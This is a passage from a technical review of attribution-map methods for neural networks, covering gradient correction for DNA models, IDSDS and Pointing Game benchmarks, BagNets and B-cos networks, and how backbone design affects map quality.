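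Because *ExplaiNN* adds up the contributions of separate filters, it can't learn how two different motifs affect each other, so no attribution method can recover such interactions from it. When Novakovsky and colleagues trained it to predict the activity of developmental enhancers (DNA regions that increase gene activity) in fruit flies, its predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with the measurements, compared with 0.68 for an ordinary deep CNN.

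### Correcting gradients for DNA

Networks usually receive each DNA letter as four numbers, one of which is 1 and the others 0. The numbers always add up to 1, so the network never trains on inputs with any other sum. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) found in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* that this adds noise to the gradient.

To see why, take a network $f$ and add a term that is zero for every real sequence:

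$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + c \,\Big(\sum_a x_{l,a} - 1\Big)$$

Here $x_{l,a}$ is the number for letter $a$ at position $l$. The two networks make identical predictions on all DNA, but their gradients for each of the four letters at that position differ by $c$. The data don't determine $c$, so it can vary from one position to the next and between trained copies of a network.

The correction subtracts the average gradient of the four letters at each position:

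$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{l,a} = G_{l,a} - \frac{1}{4} \sum_{a'} G_{l,a'}$$

For example, suppose the gradients for A, C, G and T are all 2. The uncorrected score of the letter in the sequence is 2, even though, according to the gradients, replacing it with another letter would make no difference. The corrected score is 0. If the gradients are 3, 2, 2 and 1, the corrected values are 1, 0, 0 and −1, which keeps the differences between the letters.

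Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient and the directions that keep the sum at 1. In the example with gradients of 3, 2, 2 and 1, this angle is 71 degrees. In their trained networks, it exceeded 60 degrees at about 5% to 15% of positions and 30 degrees at about 20% to 40%.

The correction was tested on the five-factor task using a shallow and a deep CNN design, each with either ReLU or exponential activations in the first layer. Each of the four resulting CNNs was trained 50 times. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the planted motifs on all three measures, for the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and a related method. It did not change the networks, so the whole improvement came from interpreting them more accurately. The amount of noise still depended on training, because larger random starting weights produced larger angles.

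The correction removes only this one source of noise. Integrated Gradients, for instance, used a baseline of all zeros, so most of its path runs through inputs whose numbers add up to less than 1. Subtracting the average doesn't change where the method evaluated the network. A shuffled DNA sequence is a safer baseline because the numbers then add up to 1 along the whole path, although the points in between still aren't real sequences. In silico mutagenesis doesn't need the correction.

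*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, a review by Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), still supports these conclusions. It states that first-layer filters learn motifs reliably only with strong constraints, such as large pooling windows or highly non-linear activations, and that correcting the gradient can reduce noise. But the review comes from Koo's group, so it is not independent confirmation. It also warns that comparisons between architectures rarely produce a clear winner, partly because researchers tune some networks more carefully than others.

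Nagai and colleagues add that a network can predict well and still respond erratically to small changes in a sequence, which makes its gradients unstable. *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution based interpretations for genomics* therefore proposes choosing networks by both their accuracy and how consistently their attribution maps highlight the same patterns across sequences. This could exclude networks with erratic maps, but a network whose maps repeat the same mistake on every sequence would also look consistent.

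## Results for large image classifiers

Tests on large image classifiers use networks pretrained on ImageNet, often called backbones. The test images are ordinary photographs with no planted shape to serve as ground truth, so each study needs a substitute. In 2024, Hesse and colleagues used the network's own response. Their score, IDSDS, compares the importance an attribution method assigns to each image patch with the effect of removing that patch on the network's output. In 2026, Nishankar and colleagues used the position of the object in the image. Both groups found that architecture affects the quality of attribution maps, but they disagree about whether it also changes the ranking of the methods.

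### Scores on ResNet-50

Hesse and colleagues list the scores of their attribution methods on ResNet-50, including these:

| Method | IDSDS |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random noise baseline | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.213 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.131 |
| Gradient, ignoring signs | 0.127 |
| Input times gradient | 0.070 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 |
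| Input times gradient with SmoothGrad | −0.005 |

RISE covers random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the output high.

Even the best of these scores, a rank correlation of 0.255, is low. If the importance values and the drops in output are roughly normally distributed, a map with this score puts two random patches in the right order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The noise baseline also scored higher than the zero baseline, although the test filled the removed patches with zeros, which should have favoured the zero baseline.

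### Architecture, depth, width and normalisation

Hesse and colleagues then changed the network. They show these comparisons as plots, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size. The accuracies below are for the fine-tuned copies they scored.

| Change | Accuracy | Effect on IDSDS |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 instead of ResNet-50 | 76.9% → 72.1% | higher |
| ViT-B/16 instead of ResNet-50 | 76.9% → 82.7% | lower |
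| ResNet-152 instead of ResNet-18 | 70.6% → 78.8% | lower |
| Wider ResNet-50 | 76.9% → 78.5% | lower for almost all methods |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 76.9% → 75.1% | higher for all methods examined |
| The same, also without the remaining biases | 75.1% → 73.3% | higher again for almost all methods |

The 50-layer and 101-layer ResNets scored between the shallowest and deepest ResNets. Greater depth also lowered the scores of VGG networks, and removing batch normalisation and biases raised them, so these effects are not specific to ResNets. No comparable experiment varied the depth or normalisation of a transformer.

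The benefit of removing biases fits the theory, since biases contribute to the output without belonging to any pixel. The effect of depth is harder to explain. Deeper networks may have noisier gradients, but they may also combine distant parts of the image more, which IDSDS handles badly because it removes one patch at a time.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how strongly networks combine distant parts of an image. They masked separate patches one at a time, added up the drops in the class score, and compared the sum with the drop from masking all the patches together. The two are equal if the network only adds up evidence from separate places. VGG-16 showed little interaction between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

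This order matches the IDSDS results for CNNs. Part of the decline with depth may therefore occur because deeper networks are harder to describe with one number per patch, whatever the attribution method. Testing this would require removing pairs of patches as well as single ones.

### BagNets

The highest score by far, 0.797, belongs to BagNet-33, a network that Brendel and Bethge designed to be easy to explain. It is a ResNet-50 in which 1 by 1 filters replace many of the 3 by 3 filters, so that each unit in the last convolutional layer receives input from only 33 by 33 pixels. The network classifies every such window separately and averages the results:

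$$f_c(x) = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c^\top h(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is one of the $P$ windows, $h(x_p)$ is a list of 2,048 features computed from it, and $w_c$ contains the weights for class $c$. The attribution map consists of the terms of this sum. The network already computes these terms when making its prediction, so they don't need to be estimated.

A BagNet nearly satisfies the assumption behind IDSDS, since windows that don't overlap contribute independently. Its score is still below 1, probably because windows straddle the borders of the deleted patches. Along one axis, a 33-pixel window can overlap a 56-pixel deleted patch in 88 positions, but it lies entirely inside the patch in only 24. In two dimensions, about 93% of the affected windows therefore contain both deleted and intact pixels.

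BagNet-33 is less accurate and slower than ResNet-50. It classified 64.2% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. Fine-tuning on images with missing patches narrowed the gap from 12 points to 8.5. Brendel and Bethge report that BagNet-33's top five guesses included the correct class for 87.6% of images, and that this fell to 80.5% with windows of 17 pixels. BagNet-33 processed 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

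A BagNet also ignores how the parts of an object fit together. Brendel and Bethge note that an image of five unconnected wheels would give the model more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle would.

Masking the image patches chosen using BagNet maps lowered the confidence of other networks, including VGG-16 and DenseNet-169, more than masking the patches chosen by several attribution methods with full access to those networks. The networks therefore seem to rely on many of the same local features as a BagNet. The result is weaker evidence that the other methods' maps were wrong, because masking many patches creates images unlike those the networks were trained on.

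### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, kept the usual architectures and changed what each unit computes. A B-cos unit scales the usual weighted sum according to how well the input $x$ and the weights $w$ point in the same direction:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1} \; \hat{w}^\top x$$

The vector $\hat{w}$ is $w$ rescaled to length 1. The unit reaches its maximum output, the length of $x$, only when the weights and input point in the same direction. With $B = 1$ the unit is linear, so an input whose cosine with the weights is 0.5 produces half the maximum output. With $B = 2$ the same input produces a quarter. Because training favors large outputs for the correct class, the weights come to resemble the patterns that identify it.

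For any one image, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on the image. Multiplying these matrices together gives one matrix $W(x)$ for the whole network, and each input's score for class $c$ follows from it:

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x, \qquad \phi_i = W_{ci}(x)\, x_i$$

The scores add up exactly to the output because the network has no biases, but they can still miss a feature's effect. For example, a unit with $B = 2$, weights (1, 0) and input (1, 1) has an output of 0.71, and the map gives all of it to the first feature. Yet setting the second feature to zero would raise the output to 1, because the input would then line up with the weights. The map leaves out this effect because it treats the cosine factor as a constant.

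A B-cos ResNet-50 scored 0.314 in the test by Hesse and colleagues. It beat every method on the ordinary ResNet-50, but its score was much closer to that of Integrated Gradients (0.255) than to that of BagNet-33 (0.797). Hesse and colleagues conclude that intrinsically explainable models win by a large margin. BagNet-33 did, but the B-cos network's margin was modest.

The B-cos network is nearly as accurate as ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 75.9% before fine-tuning compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), raising $B$ made the maps better at finding the right image in a grid of several but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 93.8% at $B = 1.25$ to 93.2% at $B = 2$ and 92.4% at $B = 2.5$. The B-cos network may also be more sensitive to missing patches. When Hesse and colleagues removed the most damaging patch from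 each image, the fine-tuned B-cos network lost 38 points of accuracy and the fine-tuned ResNet-50 lost 23.

Training a B-cos network from scratch is no longer necessary. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, showed how to rewrite a conventional network as a B-cos network with $B = 1$ and biases, without changing its predictions. They then raised $B$ to 2, removed the biases and fine-tuned the network. Fine-tuning matched the accuracy of training from scratch and was 4.7 times faster for the CNN DenseNet-121 and 9 times faster for a small vision transformer. The attribution maps were poor before fine-tuning and good afterwards, so the improvement depended on changing the network. A map from the converted network therefore can't explain the original network's predictions.

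### Accuracy and attribution quality

Hesse and colleagues plotted each network's accuracy against the best IDSDS that any method achieved on it, and the more accurate networks tended to have lower scores. This doesn't necessarily contradict the brain-scan experiment by Oliveira and colleagues, where maps improved as accuracy rose, because the two sets of networks varied in different ways. The brain-scan networks all had the VGG-16 architecture and differed in how well they had learned the task, while the ImageNet networks had all learned their task reasonably well and differed mainly in design.

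For the same gain in accuracy, adding depth lowered attribution quality more than adding width did. The B-cos network also scored higher than ResNet-50 at nearly the same accuracy. The negative relation between accuracy and attribution quality therefore does not mean that accuracy itself harms the maps. A simpler explanation is that the design choices that make networks more accurate, such as more layers and global attention, often make them harder to summarise.

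The best method also depended on the network. Variants of Grad-CAM tended to perform best on networks with high scores, while Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline tended to perform best on networks with low scores. Hesse and colleagues suggest that in simpler networks the last layer, which Grad-CAM uses, may be enough to explain the prediction. On ViT-B/16, Integrated Gradients tied for best with a version of LRP for transformers.

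### Thirteen methods on eight backbones

Nishankar and colleagues tested a wider range of transformers. Besides ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, they included Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, which restrict attention in different ways; MobileViT-v2, which mixes convolution and attention; and two sizes of EfficientViT, which uses linear attention.

They explained each network's predicted class, and 11 of the 13 methods worked on all eight networks. The main test was the Pointing Game, which uses a box around the object. A second test measured the share of importance inside the object's exact outline. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, another gradient-based method:

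| Network | Grad-CAM, box | VarGrad, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
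| Random map | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM looked nearly perfect on five of the eight networks when scored against bounding boxes. When scored against exact object outlines, no method placed more than 60% of its importance on the object on any network, and VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five networks. Grad-CAM still failed on EfficientViT-B2, where its map scored only a tenth of the way from chance to perfect, compared with about half of the way on ResNet-50.

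EfficientViT still has a final grid of 7 by 7 cells for Grad-CAM to use, but the grid contains less information about position. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much feature strength varied from cell to cell in 20 images. The standard deviation was 0.29 times the mean for EfficientViT and 0.56 times the mean for Swin. They suggest that linear attention spreads information from the whole image to every cell. This can't be the full explanation, because ViT-B/16 also lets every position attend to every other, and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on it. However, Grad-CAM used features from a slightly earlier point in ViT-B/16, which may have helped.

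EfficientViT-B2 probably did not rely on the background, although Grad-CAM highlighted it. The highest point of the Occlusion map, which is computed only from the network's outputs, was in the box in 88% of the images, and that of the Integrated Gradients map was in the box in 90%. Grad-CAM's maps were also less stable for this network than for ResNet-50. Slight noise in the image changed them about six times as much.

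Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by Pointing Game score on each network and correlated the full rankings between networks. The average correlation was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Randomly shuffled rankings would average zero. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

The benchmark's networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so size could explain some of the differences. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge this and draw conclusions only about the direction of the failures. They tested one trained copy of each network and used one random seed for the randomized methods. Retraining these networks could change the maps, but nobody knows by how much.

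The more serious problem is that a network may rely on features outside the object. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it. A map that correctly highlighted the fingers would lose points because they are not part of the fish.

### Why the studies disagree about rankings

Hesse and colleagues described the ranking of methods as "fairly stable" across VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They gave no correlation for this comparison, so part of the conflict may be a matter of wording. The studies also differ in these ways:

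| | Hesse and colleagues | Nishankar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | effect of removing each patch | box around the object |
| Part of the map that counts | total importance in each of 16 patches | the single highest pixel |
| Signs of the importance values | kept | ignored |
| Networks | two CNNs and one transformer, fine-tuned | one CNN and seven transformers, unchanged |

The average correlation depends heavily on which networks are included. In the 2026 scores, leaving out the two EfficientViTs raises it from 0.35 to 0.63. For the six methods that Nishankar and colleagues tested with exact outlines, it rises from 0.37 with all eight networks to 0.79 without the EfficientViTs. The use of boxes is therefore not the main cause of the instability.

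The choice of methods matters about as much. Without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, the average correlation for the boxes is 0.60 across all eight networks, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 rises from 0.17 to 0.87. So most of the disagreement between those two networks comes from two closely related methods that fail on one of them. The other nine methods rank in nearly the same order on both.

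Both studies included ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, which helps separate the effect of the networks from that of the score. The 2026 rankings for these two networks have a correlation of 0.48, or 0.73 without Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM++ fell from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on ViT-B/16, where its weights are unstable. So at least one method's rank changes greatly under the Pointing Game, even between networks that the 2024 study covered.

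The two scores can also differ widely for the same kind of method. Integrated Gradients scored 0.64, close to chance, in the Pointing Game on ViT-B/16, but its noise-baseline version was among the best on that network in the 2024 study. The baseline may be part of the reason. Another reason is that one noisy pixel can determine the Pointing Game result, whereas IDSDS adds up 3,136 pixels in each patch, so much of the noise cancels out. SmoothGrad, by contrast, had the best average rank in the Pointing Game, where a smooth map helps, but it lowered the IDSDS of every method that Hesse and colleagues combined it with.

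A third benchmark supports the view that a few methods cause most of the instability. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 attribution methods on two CNNs and a vision transformer, using photographs, satellite images and retinal scans. It ranked the methods on 11 measures of how well an attribution map reflects the network's behaviour. Rankings were mostly similar across architectures, except for LRP and the Grad-CAM family. The published average ranks for the CNNs and the transformer have a correlation of 0.72. Grad-CAM++ fell from fourth place on the CNNs to eleventh on the transformer. Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, came first on both.

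Klein and colleagues also found that the measures often contradicted each other, so a stable average can hide large changes in individual measures. Expected Gradients, also called Gradient SHAP, ranked only seventh or eighth out of 11 methods in the Pointing Game on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared maps from two CNNs for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Grad-CAM's maps were the most alike across the two networks, which suggested that the method depends little on architecture. The later failures occurred on transformers, which this comparison did not include.

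The conflict is therefore smaller than it looks. Rankings are moderately stable across CNNs and many transformers, with large exceptions for the Grad-CAM family. The largest exception occurred with linear attention, and the 2024 study by Hesse and colleagues included no network of that type. Its score, IDSDS, also differs too much from the Pointing Game for the two to produce the same ranking. Computing IDSDS for Grad-CAM on EfficientViT would show whether the method also fails there by that measure.

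### Choosing a backbone

Some evidence favours a shallower CNN, or one without batch normalisation, for an engineer who needs reliable attribution maps and can accept lower accuracy. A B-cos network offers a modest improvement with almost no loss of accuracy, and conversion makes this option practical for existing networks. A BagNet is worth considering when someone needs to know exactly how much each small region contributed and the arrangement of the regions doesn't matter much.

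If the backbone is already fixed, the attribution method is worth testing on that network. Grad-CAM took only about 0.03 seconds per image in the 2026 benchmark, but its good results on ResNet-50 are weak evidence that it will work well on a network with linear attention. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image, so comparing the two on 100 images would take about 18 minutes. If they regularly highlight different regions, an engineer can replace some of those regions and see which ones change the prediction.

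These results don't justify predictions about untested kinds of network. The failure on linear attention comes from two sizes of a single model family, so another design with linear attention might keep more information about position. Neither main study included state-space models. Stefani and colleagues tested one, but they compared its maps with where people looked, which doesn't show what the network used. The ImageNet results may also not hold for networks with the same architecture but different pre-training, which changed the maps considerably in the brain-scan experiment.
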